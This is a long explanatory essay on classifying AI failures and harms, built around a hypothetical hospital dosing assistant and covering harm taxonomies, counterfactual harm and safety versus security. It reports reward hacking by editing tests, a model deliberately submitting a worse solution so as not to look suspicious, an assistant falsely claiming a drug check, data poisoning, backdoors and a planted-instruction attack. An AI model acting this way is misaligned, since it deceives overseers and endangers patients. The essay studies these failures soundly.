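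Reward-seeking can begin as a failure of either specification or robustness. If the grader rewarded the right answers throughout training, but the model learned to please graders instead of doing the job, the failure resembles that of the coin agent. If the grader rewarded cheating, the reward itself was wrong. Rewarding cheating does seem to produce reward-seeking. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b on programming tasks where it learned to pass by editing the tests. Højmark and colleagues found that this version sided with the grader far more than the original model did, even on harmless questions of programming style, with an average shift of 86 percentage points against 33. A second reward-hacking model, built from Kimi K2.5, showed a much smaller effect. When the grader's taste conflicted with the users' on one such question,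 the gap rose only from 0 to 7 points. A flaw in one reward can thus create a general habit of siding with the grader, though the strength of the effect differs between models.

The usual repairs also work less well on a reward-seeking model. The coin agent improved once the researchers added levels in which the coin was not at the end, because running to the end then earned less. Højmark and colleagues argue that more varied training may do nothing to a reward-seeking model that correctly guesses what its graders want. The model will do whatever the new situations reward and score as well as a model with the right goal. Correcting the reward has a similar limit, since the model will follow the corrected grader only as long as it believes a grader is there. No experiment has yet confirmed this argument, but it is hard to see how the score alone could distinguish the two models.

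In the o3 run, the preference for the grader generally grew as training went on. This complicates the claim that training tends to correct robustness problems by itself, because the same pressure to collect reward that makes an agent more reliable may also lead it to study the grader.

The distinction between specification and robustness is therefore still useful for language models, but more for describing how a fault was introduced than for predicting what the finished model will do next. Some behaviour fits neither class well. Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos model, after obtaining the correct answers to a task without permission, submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model was not maximising its literal score, since it gave up points to avoid suspicion, and nothing suggests that it was confused. The example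 does not settle whether the model could have meant to deceive anyone.

### Placing the four overdoses

Leike and colleagues' test classifies the first three versions of the dosing case, though other definitions of robustness would change some of the labels.

| Version | Class | Reason | Possible dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the reward favours speed and leaves out drug interactions | Specification | The hospital wanted a dose that was safe alongside the patient's other medicines, and the reward ignored them | Little, if the developers admit what they rewarded |
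| B: a new clinic writes percentages | Robustness (distributional shift) | The reward was for a correct dose, but the notes differ from those in training | Training data without percentages could count as an incomplete specification |
| C: somebody plants an instruction | Robustness (adversaries) | The reward was right and an outsider interfered | Article 15 of the AI Act would put it under cybersecurity |

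Version B also shows that the definition of goal misgeneralization is provisional. Most people would say that the assistant was trying to calculate the right volume and misread a number, so that its ability failed rather than its goal. But if three examples were enough to teach it percentages, it would already have the ability under Shah and colleagues' definition. One could then say that its goal was to "treat every strength as milligrams per millilitre" and that it pursued this goal without error. This seems a strained description of a misreading, which suggests that the definition needs a better account of what a goal is.

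Version D is hard to classify because it contains two errors, the misplaced decimal point and the false report of a check. The decimal error occurred on an ordinary note with no attacker involved. If the reward was for correct doses, $R$ and $R^*$ match on this point, so the formal test classifies the error as a robustness failure by default. But most definitions of robustness refer to unusual conditions, and there were none here. "Inaccuracy" would be a better word, and the AI Act is right to treat accuracy separately from robustness.

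The false report looks like a specification problem, because the hospital wanted real checks and the reward was given for any answer that mentioned one. But the supplier might produce a written rule that the assistant must never claim a check it had not made. In that case the developers' rule was right but the graders could not see whether a check had taken place, and the hospital and the supplier would argue about whether the rule or the reward was the specification.

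There is a further complication, because a reward can be wrong without having taught the bad habit. Suppose that in training the drug tables were always available, and nearly every answer that mentioned a check had really made one. The reward would have paid for a lie but almost never had the chance. The assistant may simply have learned that good answers contain the sentence, and gone on writing it when no check took place. That is closer to the coin agent than to the boat. A supplier with access to the training records could investigate:

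| What the supplier finds | Likely explanation | Where to start |
|---|---|---|
| Many training answers claimed checks that never took place, and scored well | The reward taught the false claim | Score each claim against the log of look-ups in the drug tables |
| Almost every answer that claimed a check had made one | Goal misgeneralization | Add training cases in which the tables are unavailable |
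| The false claims stop when the assistant believes that its grader reads the log | Reward-seeking | Compare claims with the log during use as well as in training |

These findings can overlap, since an assistant that began with an innocent habit might later learn that the habit is rewarded. Version D is also an assurance problem in Ortega and Maini's sense, because the pharmacist could not see whether the assistant had consulted the tables. The hospital can fix the assurance problem without settling the rest by making the software print "checked" only when the log contains a matching look-up.

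## The harm-centred view: who is hurt and how

A patient who receives ten times the right dose suffers the same injury and loses the same wages whatever caused the mistake. Many researchers who study the social effects of AI therefore look at how people were harmed before they look at what happened in the software.

*Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) counts harm from systems that work as intended, as engineers who start from hazards also do. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2022) quotes someone who kept receiving adverts for maternity clothes after a miscarriage and had no way to tell the app to stop. The advertising system had presumably guessed the pregnancy correctly, so an engineer looking for failures might record nothing. Shelby and colleagues say that lists of failures help people examine how a technology might go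 wrong but are less useful for working out who would suffer.

### Five ways to sort harms

Much of this work grew out of the distinction between allocative and representational harm, which became standard in machine learning from about 2017. A system causes *allocative harm* when it withholds opportunities, resources or information from a disadvantaged group, for example by ranking men's job applications above women's. It causes *representational harm* when it reinforces a group's low standing. In 2013 Latanya Sweeney reported that online adverts containing the word "arrest" appeared more often beside names common among Black Americans than beside those common among white Americans. Such an advert may not deprive anyone of a job or a loan, so a count of material losses would leave out the representational harm.

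Shelby and colleagues kept both terms and added three more classes. They reviewed 172 papers and frameworks, mostly from computing research, and grouped the harms described in them. They wrote for practitioners who know little about harms and want to anticipate those a product might cause.

| Class | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Representational | A system reinforces unjust beliefs about a social group | A search for "unprofessional hairstyles" returns a disproportionate number of pictures of Black women |
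| Allocative | A system withholds resources or opportunities from a disadvantaged group | Advertisers choose who sees housing adverts by race |
| Quality-of-service | A system works worse for some groups | Speech recognition has an error rate of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers |
| Interpersonal | A system damages relations between people, or someone's health, privacy or control over their life | An abuser interferes with a former partner's car through its app |
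| Societal | Systems damage institutions, culture, the economy or the environment | Automated accounts spread propaganda |

The five classes contain 20 sub-types, which overlap. "Alienation", for instance, appears under both representational and quality-of-service harm. Shelby and colleagues found more than one type of harm in about 80% of the articles, and they advise users to consider several types at once. The classification therefore works better as a checklist than as a way to count harms. They also warn that the literature they reviewed is mainly academic and Western, and that a list can distract people from harms it leaves out. Bodily injury shares one sub-type, "diminished health and well-being", with emotional distress and damage to reputation, so a hospital would want finer divisions.

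Hoffmann and Frase, writing for CSET, developed their framework from events rather than literature, drawing on a year spent classifying about 100 cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports. They divide harm into *tangible* harm, which other people can observe and verify, such as a broken arm or lost income, and *intangible* harm, such as psychological harm or a violation of rights. One event can cause both. For example, the Dutch tax authority, using a risk model, wrongly accused thousands of families of benefit fraud. Many fell into debt, a tangible harm, and the model singled out immigrant families, an intangible harm.

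The division between tangible and intangible harm reflects how easily people agree that harm occurred. Hoffmann and Frase's annotators disagreed more often about intangible harm. For example, a Scottish football club's automatic camera kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball, and it was unclear whether the fans or the referee had been harmed or only annoyed. Keeping such cases separate makes the rest of the data more consistent, but it does not rank harms by importance, since a wrongful accusation may hurt someone far more than a scraped knee.

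Hoffmann and Frase let each organisation define its own categories within a common structure, so that organisations can combine their records. But they all must apply the same condition, that the harm would not have occurred without the AI's behaviour. The 2018 collision in Arizona in which a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian counts as an AI harm, because the car's software had trouble recognising jaywalkers. The 2017 crash in Delhi in which a driverless train hit a wall does not count, because staff had failed to apply the brakes after maintenance.

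The contents of such records depend on what their makers chose to track. In their own version for the AI Incident Database, Hoffmann and Frase left out psychological harm and privacy, partly because the reports made other intangible harms easier to assess. Those records are therefore not evidence that psychological harm is rare. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* has since extended the CSET categories to 13, including psychological harm, and uses a language model to rate each on five levels from negligible to catastrophic. Because it rates single incidents, it still misses harms that build up across many events, such as the displacement of workers. Shelby and colleagues' societal class covers these cumulative harms.

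Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* that existing taxonomies mostly serve governments and practitioners and neglect the wider public. They designed AIAAIC's taxonomy so that citizens and campaign groups could use it to report violations. More than 25 volunteers joined the project from June 2023. They surveyed about 50 users of AIAAIC's repository, drew on its 1,500 or more incidents and on human rights charters, and then tested drafts by classifying entries separately and revising definitions where their classifications differed. The taxonomy has nine main categories and 69 sub-categories, which allow precise reports but also give two people more ways to classify the same incident differently.

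The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that advises on economic policy, started from harm to define an AI incident, mainly for policymakers, and maintains a public monitor of such incidents. Hutiri, Papakyriakopoulos and Xiang (2024), in *Not My Voice!*, report that it sorts harms by type, severity, scope and geographic scale, and by whether they are reversible, recurring or direct. Sorting by type alone would group nausea in ten patients with a death in one as physical harm, although they differ in severity and scope.

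Hutiri and colleagues object that existing taxonomies record which harm occurred but neglect who suffered it and who was responsible. They studied 35 incidents involving artificial speech, including cases where someone used a synthetic voice to report a false emergency and police forced their way into a home. The police were victims of the deception and also did some of the damage. The objection is a little unfair to Hoffmann and Frase, who require every record to include an affected person or thing. But Hutiri and colleagues also usefully ask how that person relates to the system. The patient suffers from the dosing assistant's mistakes without ever touching it, so a warning on the screen can reach only the pharmacist who uses it.

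### When a list of harms includes causes

Some lists that appear to sort harms also sort causes. Laura Weidinger and colleagues published an influential taxonomy of risks from language models in 2021, and Ai2's *Risks & Harms Taxonomy Resources for Foundation Models*, a catalogue from the Allen Institute for AI, gives its six areas:

- discrimination, exclusion and toxicity;
- information hazards, such as leaks of private data;
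- misinformation harms;
- malicious uses;
- harms from interaction between people and computers;
- harms relating to automation, access and the environment.

"Malicious uses" is defined by what somebody meant to do and "misinformation harms" by what reached the public, so a fraudster who uses a model to write false medical advice belongs under both. Weidinger and colleagues' 2022 version separates observed risks from anticipated ones, but this does not remove the overlap, and a later six-part scheme listed by Ai2 still puts malicious use beside the harms. Keeping malicious use as its own category is practical because stopping a fraudster takes different measures from correcting an honest error. However, it also means that totals for the six areas do not show how much of each harm occurred.

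MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds benchmarks, uses "hazard" differently, to mean a category of dangerous content, such as answers that encourage theft. According to the AI Alliance's *MLCommons Taxonomy of Hazards*, version 0.5 of the MLCommons safety benchmark lists 13 hazards and tests for seven: violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, indiscriminate weapons, suicide and self-harm, and hate. The AI Alliance attributes the choice of word to the taxonomy's focus on activities that are illegal in most countries and pose significant risks.

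Instructions for building a bomb are a potential source of harm, so they are also a hazard under the ISO/IEC definition. A wrong drug dose is a hazard under that definition too, even in a polite and lawful answer, but none of the seven categories covers unintentional errors of this kind. A hospital that read that a model had passed a test for "hazards" could easily conclude, wrongly, that the test covered dosing errors.

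In *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI*, Khan and Prithula (2026) try to make the choice of harms less arbitrary by checking it against ethical theories. They list more than 66 types of harm in 11 categories. For each category, they rate whether each of 11 theories, from utilitarianism to environmental ethics, condemns it directly, indirectly, only under some conditions, or not at all. Physical or medical harm scores highest, with an average of 2.91 out of 3, because ten theories condemn it directly and environmental ethics does so indirectly. Digital and technological harm has the lowest average, 1.64.

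Khan and Prithula report strong consensus on nine categories and moderate consensus on the other two, with very small p-values. These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because the test compares each category's average score with zero, which a category would get only if every theory were neutral on it. The ratings also appear to be the researchers' own reading of each theory. The list mixes causes with harms, since it includes "exposure to cyberattack".

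Their more useful addition for a hospital is to record how long a harm lasts and whether anyone can reverse it. Many of the theories treat a permanent injury as worse than one that heals, though duty-based theories give this less weight. Khan and Prithula define harm as any adverse effect or damage, "either intentionally or not". Their definition therefore does not depend on intent, but "adverse" implies a comparison, and they do not specify what to compare the effect with.

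### Worse off than what?

The gap matters because lawmakers rely on the word "harm". Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, counted more than 25 uses of "harm" or "harmful" in the proposal for the EU's AI Act. The most widely accepted definition among philosophers is the *counterfactual comparative account*, under which an action harms a person if they would have been better off without it.

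Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this account into a formula and used two treatments to show why it matters. Half of the patients with a certain disease die if nobody treats them. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the remaining 20%. For every 1,000 patients, the results are:

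| | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 500 | 200 | 200 |
| Patients who live but would have died untreated | – | 300 | 400 |
| Patients who die but would have lived untreated | – | 0 | 100 |

A program that looked only at survival would rate the treatments equally. Richens and colleagues say that doctors prefer Treatment 1, because everyone who dies after it would have died anyway. Leaving aside differences between patients, they measure the harm done by an action $a$ that led to outcome $y$ as

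$$h(a,y)=\sum_{y^*}P(Y_{\bar a}=y^*\mid a,y)\,\max\{0,\;U(y^*)-U(y)\}$$

Here $\bar a$ is the default action used for comparison, $y^*$ is an outcome that might have followed from it, and $U$ measures how good an outcome is for the patient. Because of the "max", only cases where the patient would have done better under the default action count as harm. A patient who dies after Treatment 2 had a 50% chance of living untreated, so if survival is worth 1 and death 0, the harm is 0.5. Since 20% of patients given Treatment 2 die, its expected harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, compared with zero for Treatment 1.

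A program can then subtract the expected harm, multiplied by a chosen weight $\lambda$, from the expected benefit to the patient. Treatment 1 scores 0.8 and Treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1$\lambda$, so any positive weight favours Treatment 1. Richens and colleagues also tried this on a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, based on pooled trial data. A dose somewhat below the one with the greatest average effect could cut the expected harm by 90% while reducing the effect by only 2%.

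The harm rate is difficult to measure because no patient both takes a treatment and goes without it. A trial of either treatment would show 80% survival, against 50% without treatment, and those figures are compatible with any harm rate from 0 to 20%. Calculating the 10% figure for Treatment 2 requires knowing that the drug is as likely to kill people who would have recovered without treatment as people who would not.

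Philosophers have a different objection, called *preemption*. Suppose the assistant's overdose kills a patient whom a faulty pump would have killed a minute later. The patient would have been no better off without the overdose, so on the simple account the overdose did no harm, which is hard to believe. Beckers and colleagues discuss the philosopher Ben Bradley's version, in which Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball hits him. They reply that the comparison should hold some actual facts fixed, such as the fact that the cannonball did not kill Batman. With that fact fixed, he would have lived if he had not had the heart attack. Under their definition, an event harms someone if it causes an outcome that is worse than an alternative and falls below a default level of well-being.

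Richens and colleagues reach the same verdict by leaving out some of an action's effects. If Alice robs Bob just before Eve would have done so, they ignore Alice's effect on Eve and find that Alice harmed Bob. Beckers and colleagues object that this lets an analyst choose which effects to ignore until the answer looks right. Richens and colleagues reply with the case of a drowning soldier whose officer stays on the bank. The soldier dies either way, because one enemy sharpshooter will kill him if the officer attempts a rescue and another will kill him if the officer does not. But Beckers and colleagues' method lets an analyst hold fixed the fact that the first sharpshooter never fired, and conclude that the officer harmed the soldier by staying put. Both accounts handle the standard cases, and each seems to need some human judgement in the harder ones.

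The choice of baseline causes more trouble in practice. If Alice decides not to give Bob a set of golf clubs, he is worse off than if she had, yet few people would say she harmed him. Richens and colleagues avoid this result by making "no gift" the default action. If Alice were a shop assistant and Bob had already paid, the default would be to hand over the clubs, and keeping them would harm him. Beckers and colleagues set a default level of well-being instead of a default action. They argue that this works better when a doctor follows the guidelines in giving a drug and the patient has a rare allergic reaction. If following the guidelines is the default action, the doctor did no harm, which seems wrong. Richens and colleagues reply that anyone asking whether the drug harmed the patient should compare it with no drug.

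Beckers and colleagues describe a dispute that a hospital could face. An AI system reads brain scans more accurately overall than doctors, but it misses one patient's operable tumour and the patient dies. The family compares this outcome with what a human would probably have found. The hospital says that using the system was the best policy, and that only outcomes possible under that policy are relevant. Beckers and colleagues see it as a strength that their definition can express both positions. The definition shows exactly where the two sides differ, but a court would still have to choose the default for comparison, and that choice would decide the case.

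In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) raise the newer objection that counting harmed patients can rank three treatments in a circle. In their invented example, patients have latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not yet made them ill. Outcomes range from 1 (death) to 6 (a cure without side effects).

| Option | Outcomes | Average |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die (1), 5/6 still have latent infection (4) | 3.5 |
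| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensive drug resistance (2), 1/2 recover with side effects (5) | 3.5 |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop lesser drug resistance (3), 1/6 recover without side effects (6) | 3.5 |

At least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than on no treatment, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. A hospital that switched treatments after each comparison would end up using weak antibiotics, although at least two-thirds of its patients would have done better with no treatment. Sawant and Stensrud prefer to compare average outcomes, which can never rank treatments in a circle.

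The objection is sound for a hospital that updates its standard treatment after each trial. It applies less strongly to Richens and colleagues, who weigh the size of each loss and can keep one baseline throughout. Each treatment then has a single score, so the ranking cannot be circular. Comparing averages also has a drawback, because it makes Treatments 1 and 2 equal again. Someone who thinks it matters whether a drug killed people who would have lived has reason to keep the counterfactual account, even though counterfactual harm is difficult to estimate.

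### One injury, one label

Suppose that the wrong dose in each of the four versions of the dosing case causes the same kidney damage in the same patient. The main schemes then classify the injury as follows:

| Scheme | Versions A, B, C and D |
|---|---|
| Shelby and colleagues | Interpersonal harm: diminished health and well-being |
| Hoffmann and Frase | Tangible harm: harm to physical health or safety |
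| OECD dimensions | The same type, severity and scale |
| Khan and Prithula | Physical or medical harm: bodily harm and injury |
| Richens and colleagues | The same loss, measured against the right dose |

Under Weidinger and colleagues' areas, version C would probably count as a malicious use and the other three as misinformation harms. The patient's kidneys are in the same state in all four versions, so the difference in classification comes entirely from the cause.

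The versions can also differ in harms beyond this one injury. In version B, only patients of the new clinic receive overdoses. If most of those patients belong to one ethnic minority, Shelby and colleagues' quality-of-service class also applies, but the hospital would notice only if it compared error rates between groups. In version D, staff who discover that the assistant made up its safety check may stop trusting the assistant, and Hoffmann and Frase would count that loss of trust as a separate, intangible harm.

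The baseline can also change the amount of harm. In version A, the assistant ignores a drug interaction. Suppose the hospital's doctors, working without the assistant, would have missed the interaction three times in ten and prescribed the same dose. The expected harm relative to what the doctors would have done is then 70% of the expected harm relative to the right dose. The supplier would prefer the doctors as the baseline and the patient the right dose, so a contract should state which one applies.

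CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* argues that preventing harm requires a better understanding of how the use of AI leads to it in practice. A record that lists only "kidney damage" is enough to decide who needs treatment and compensation, but it doesn't explain how the damage happened. The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* includes both CSET's harm categories and a separate taxonomy that records a system's goal, technology and technical failure, so a researcher can look up separately what happened to people and what went wrong in the software.

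## Does intent separate attacks from accidents?

Of the four dosing errors, only version C, with its planted instruction, involved someone who meant to cause trouble. A hospital might therefore give C to its security team and the others to its safety team, following a common rule that safety deals with unintended harm and security with intended harm. The University of York's *Impact of security on safety*, guidance for people who build robots and autonomous systems, similarly describes security as the prevention of loss "arising from malicious causes". But it also advises them to consider attacks when they assess safety, because an attack can create a hazard. Under that advice, both of the hospital's teams would work on the overdose in version C.

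### A message changed by noise or by Eve

The main reason for sorting by intent is that attacks and accidents may need different defences. Lin, Sun and Shroff, in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, illustrate this with a message from Alice to Bob. Random noise on the line may corrupt it, or an adversary called Eve may alter it. Alice can guard against noise by adding a *checksum*, a number calculated from the message. Bob repeats the calculation and rejects the message if his result differs. A checksum doesn't protect against Eve, who can work out the right one for her altered message. Alice instead needs a *message authentication code*, which she calculates from the message and a secret key she shares with Bob.

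Suppose a ward orders 125 milligrams of a drug, and the checksum is the last digit of the sum of the dose's digits. Since 1 + 2 + 5 = 8, the ward sends 125 and 8. If noise turns 125 into 175, the digits add up to 13, so the checksum should be 3, and the pharmacy notices the mismatch. This checksum catches every change to a single digit of the dose. But an attacker can send 175 with a 3, and the pharmacy will accept it every time.

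The comparison is a strong reason to ask, before building anything, whether an adversary might turn up, but a weaker reason to sort events by intent afterwards. Almost any change to the message, whether from noise or from Eve, makes the authentication codes disagree, and Bob cannot tell from the mismatch which of them caused it. A consultant hired by the hospital to test the line could defeat the checksum the same way Eve does, but without malice. Both know about the check and choose a message that will pass it, whereas noise does not depend on the check.

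Lin and colleagues define AI safety as a system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm to people, environments or institutions. They define AI security as a system's resilience against intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. These definitions differ in what is at risk as well as in intent, so some events don't fit easily into either. For example, a fraudster who uses an unrestricted model to write scam letters intends the harm but doesn't attack the model. Lin and colleagues put deliberate misuse of chatbots under security, although their formal definition of security doesn't seem to cover this case.

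### Microsoft's two lists

Microsoft and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center made the fullest early use of the rule. In *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues (2019) listed 11 intentional failures, in which an adversary tries to subvert a system, and six unintended ones. They revised the lists after working with Microsoft teams, 23 outside partners, standards organisations and governments. Microsoft then gave all its engineers who build machine-learning systems a guide to likely threats, and its security staff a standard process for classifying vulnerabilities. Few other taxonomies in this field have changed how a large company works in this way.

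| Group | Failures |
|---|---|
| Intentional, no access rule broken (7) | Altering an input; poisoning training data; recovering private features; finding out whether a record was in the training data; copying a model through queries; making a model do a different task; making physical objects that fool a model |
| Intentional, access rule broken (4) | A provider recovering a customer's training data; tampering with a model that others download; a provider planting a backdoor; exploiting ordinary software bugs |
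| Unintended (6) | Reward hacking; side effects; distributional shift; natural adversarial examples; common corruptions such as fog; incomplete testing |

In seven of the 11 attacks, the attacker breaks no access rule in the traditional technical sense. For example, researchers copied a credit-risk model by sending it 1,150 queries within 10 minutes, all of which any customer could have sent. Such attacks are hard to detect because the log shows only permitted use and does not record why somebody sent a query. They also raise a legal difficulty, since laws against hacking often depend on whether a person entered a system without permission.

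A similar weakness can appear in lists of both attacks and accidents. A *perturbation attack* is an adversarial attack that alters an input, for example by adding noise to a normal X-ray so that a program classifies it as abnormal. A *natural adversarial example* is an unaltered input that the program gets wrong. Researchers find these by searching through inputs for such errors, a method called *hard negative mining*. Either kind of error may show that the program relies on the wrong features of an image.

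The two lists also record different information. Siva Kumar and colleagues state whether each attack compromises confidentiality, integrity or availability, but for all six unintended failures they list "safety of the system". The lists therefore show which attacks expose private data but not which accidents do. Siva Kumar and colleagues' definition of an unintended failure is also too narrow for their own examples, because it requires an outcome that is "formally correct but completely unsafe". That fits the assistant in version A, which did what its reward encouraged, but not a program that misreads a photograph because of fog.

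In one of their examples, which is close to the dosing case, researchers corrupted the data from which a program learned to predict doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Malicious samples at a rate of 8% changed the dose by about 75% for half of the patients. Random clerical errors at the same rate would probably do less damage because many would cancel out, whereas an attacker can choose errors that push in one direction. But a clinic that always recorded doses in the wrong unit could also push the program in one direction, without any malice.

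### Tay and its users

Microsoft's chatbot Tay shows how hard it can be to establish intent. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within about a day, after it posted racist and other offensive messages. The company blamed a coordinated attack by some users. Siva Kumar and colleagues list the episode as a poisoning attack, because Tay learned from some of its conversations, and these affected later ones.

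Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, instead give Tay as an example of a grey area, in which casual users provoke a system out of curiosity or for amusement. Some of Tay's users may have wanted to embarrass Microsoft, others may have been joking, and a few may have meant what they wrote. Nobody could tell their motives from the wording of the messages alone. Whatever the motive, Microsoft would have needed to make much the same fix, by controlling what Tay learned from strangers.

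*Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015) discusses a similar case among dangers that arise independently within a system. IBM's question-answering system Watson swore excessively after learning from bad data. Tay and Watson both picked up bad language from human writing, but only Tay is used as an example of an attack. The difference is that some of Tay's users knew they were influencing it.

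### Two questions in one rule

The problem with the common rule predates chatbots. In *The SEMA referential framework*, Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet (2010) compared definitions of safety and security in power grids, nuclear generation and telecommunications, and found inconsistencies and overlaps. Their framework treats intent and direction of harm as separate questions, both of which the TAILOR handbook's chapter on safety also raises. SEMA stands for the four possible answers, which are system, environment, malicious and accidental.

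Many definitions separate safety from security by both intent and the direction of harm. In *Formalized Risk Assessment for Safety and Security* (2017), for example, safety requires that the system not harm the world by accident, and security requires that the world not harm the system on purpose. These definitions leave out accidental damage to the system and deliberate damage done with it. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), a proposal for Chinese computer science, uses the direction of harm and doesn't mention intent. Intent and direction give the same classification for the first two events below and different ones for the others.

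| Event | By intent | By direction of harm |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant misreads a new clinic's percentages and recommends an overdose | Safety | Safety |
| A thief steals the assistant's model | Security | Security |
| An employee accidentally deletes the assistant's drug tables | Safety | Security |
| A fraudster uses a working model to write scam letters | Security | Safety |

Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet designed SEMA to make such differences in meaning explicit to people working on the same project. This seems more realistic than asking every industry to adopt one meaning. A hospital and a supplier that disagreed about the deleted drug tables could each say which question they were answering before they decided who should make the backups.

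An earlier distinction, from a 1992 paper by Burns and colleagues, relies on the sequence of causes. As summarised in MERgE's *Recommendations for Security and Safety Co-engineering*, a survey by a European research project, a computer system is safety-critical if its failure, together with ordinary conditions around it, is enough to cause harm. It is security-critical if its failure creates a vulnerability that somebody else must then exploit before harm occurs. Version B is a safety-critical case, because the misread percentage leads straight to a wrong dose. If the assistant instead displayed a staff password, the case would be security-critical, because patients would be unharmed until somebody used it. This definition still refers to an attack, but an engineer can see from it, and not from a label based on intent, that a security-critical failure leaves one more step at which to intervene.

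Qi and colleagues note that the Chinese *anquan* and the Russian *bezopasnost* can each mean either safety or security. This ambiguity mattered when the United States considered sharing nuclear expertise with other countries. The US could often share techniques for preventing accidents, but explaining how it protected its own sites might have revealed their weaknesses. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* proposes keeping *anquan* for safety and using *anbao* for security.

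### Managing accidents and attacks together

Qi and colleagues argue that anyone who manages AI risk must explicitly cover both accidents and attacks, whatever definitions they use. Otherwise researchers might call for "AI safety" rules and expect them to include security, while officials who use the narrower meaning leave it out. Something similar has happened with medical devices. American regulators already required manufacturers to manage safety risks, but in 2014 the Food and Drug Administration issued separate guidance to make sure they considered cybersecurity, and in 2022 Congress passed a law requiring them to.

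They also explain why one test cannot cover both kinds of risk. An engineer who wants fewer accidents usually tries to reduce the average loss over ordinary inputs. An engineer who expects an attacker tries to reduce the largest loss that the attacker could cause. If $\theta$ stands for the settings of a system, $x$ for an input and $L$ for the loss, these two aims are

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,[L(\theta,x)] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_{\theta}\ \max_{x\in X}\ L(\theta,x)$$

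where $D$ describes how often each ordinary input occurs and $X$ is the set of inputs that the attacker could choose. The two aims can favour different systems. Suppose a hospital has to choose between two dosing assistants:

| | Assistant P | Assistant Q |
|---|---|---|
| How often it fails | 1 note in 1,000 | 1 note in 100,000 |
| What it recommends when it fails | Twice the right dose | Ten times the right dose |
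| Average excess per note, in multiples of the right dose | 0.001 | 0.00009 |
| Largest excess an attacker could cause | 1 | 9 |

Q is about 11 times better on ordinary notes, but nine times worse if an attacker can write notes that trigger the failure. If a supplier published only the average, Q would look like the obvious choice. The hospital needs both figures and some idea of how easily a stranger could get a note into a patient's file.

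Because the two tests differ, a safeguard can succeed against accidents and fail against attackers. Qi and colleagues give the example of training language models to refuse harmful requests, which reduces accidental harm even though determined users can get around it. They object to critics who treat every successful attack as proof that such training is worthless, but they also warn against ignoring attackers. Word counts are crude evidence, but in a 2023 report on a language model, written by Touvron and colleagues at Meta, Qi and colleagues found 299 matches for "safety" and only five for "security", none of which concerned the security of AI.

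Managing both risks together also helps when reducing one increases the other. MERgE points out that safety engineers avoid changing a certified system because they may have to certify it again, while security engineers need to fix new vulnerabilities quickly. If a hospital left these decisions to separate teams, the safety team might block the security team's updates.

*Managing Inherent Risk* (2026), which concerns defence systems, raises a related question: who causes the risks that a protective measure creates? Suppose the hospital limits the infusion pump's maximum dose because it fears planted instructions, and the pump then refuses an unusually high dose that a patient needs. The attacker could count as the cause, since the limit would be unnecessary without the threat of attack. But the designers chose the limit and could have let a doctor override it, so the attacker could also be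 seen as part of the context for their design. The second description is more useful to the hospital, which can change the pump but has little control over the attacker. *Managing Inherent Risk* concludes that safety engineering must include malicious action.

*Generative AI and LLMs for Critical Infrastructure Protection* criticises scholars who attribute security risks to deliberate acts and safety risks to errors, because many attacks start with a user's mistake. In version C, a clerk might have added the document to the patient's file without checking who sent it. The overdose would then have both a malicious and an accidental cause, and training the clerk might prevent more overdoses than finding the attacker.

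Intent matters more when a court decides who should pay. Qi and colleagues suggest that an American company could be liable if it released a model without safeguards and someone was harmed. If the company had followed best practice and a user bypassed the safeguards, a court might find that the user's act broke the causal link between the company and the harm. They stress that this law is unsettled, but the chance of avoiding liability gives a supplier a financial reason to call an event an attack, so the hospital should not let the supplier classify its own incidents.

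### Risks that nobody intends

Classifying events as accidents or attacks focuses attention on the event and whoever was closest to it. In 2019, the policy researchers Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe argued that this leaves out *structural risks*, which arise from the way a technology changes people's incentives and circumstances. Their example was European railways before the First World War. The railways worked, and using them to move troops was not misuse. But some historians think they made the war more likely, because each government feared that its rivals would mobilise first.

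Hospitals could face a smaller version of this problem. Suppose several compete on cost, and one finds that its dosing assistant lets it employ fewer pharmacists. The others follow to avoid losing contracts. Each can defend its decision, and nobody wants more overdoses, but the region now has fewer people who would notice one. An investigator could trace a later death to a misplaced decimal point and correctly record an accident, but repairing the assistant would still leave fewer pharmacists to catch other errors.

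Structural risk therefore works poorly as a third option beside "attack" and "accident" on an incident form, because the same death can have both an accidental trigger and a structural cause. It works better as a separate question about the conditions that made the event likely. The answer will usually be less certain than the one about the trigger, since the hospital would have to estimate what would have happened if its competitors had behaved differently.

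### Whose intent counts?

A taxonomy that classifies events by intent has to specify whose intent counts, because developers, users and bystanders have intentions as well as attackers. Some researchers also ask what the AI system itself was trying to do.

Yampolskiy sorts dangerous systems by how and when they became dangerous. His matrix has four causes (on purpose, by mistake, the environment, and independently) and two stages (before and after deployment). "On purpose" includes a programmer or janitor who sabotages a system during development, and a user who lies to it after deployment. "The environment" includes a cosmic ray that flips a bit in the computer's memory. "Independently" refers to changes that a system makes to itself.

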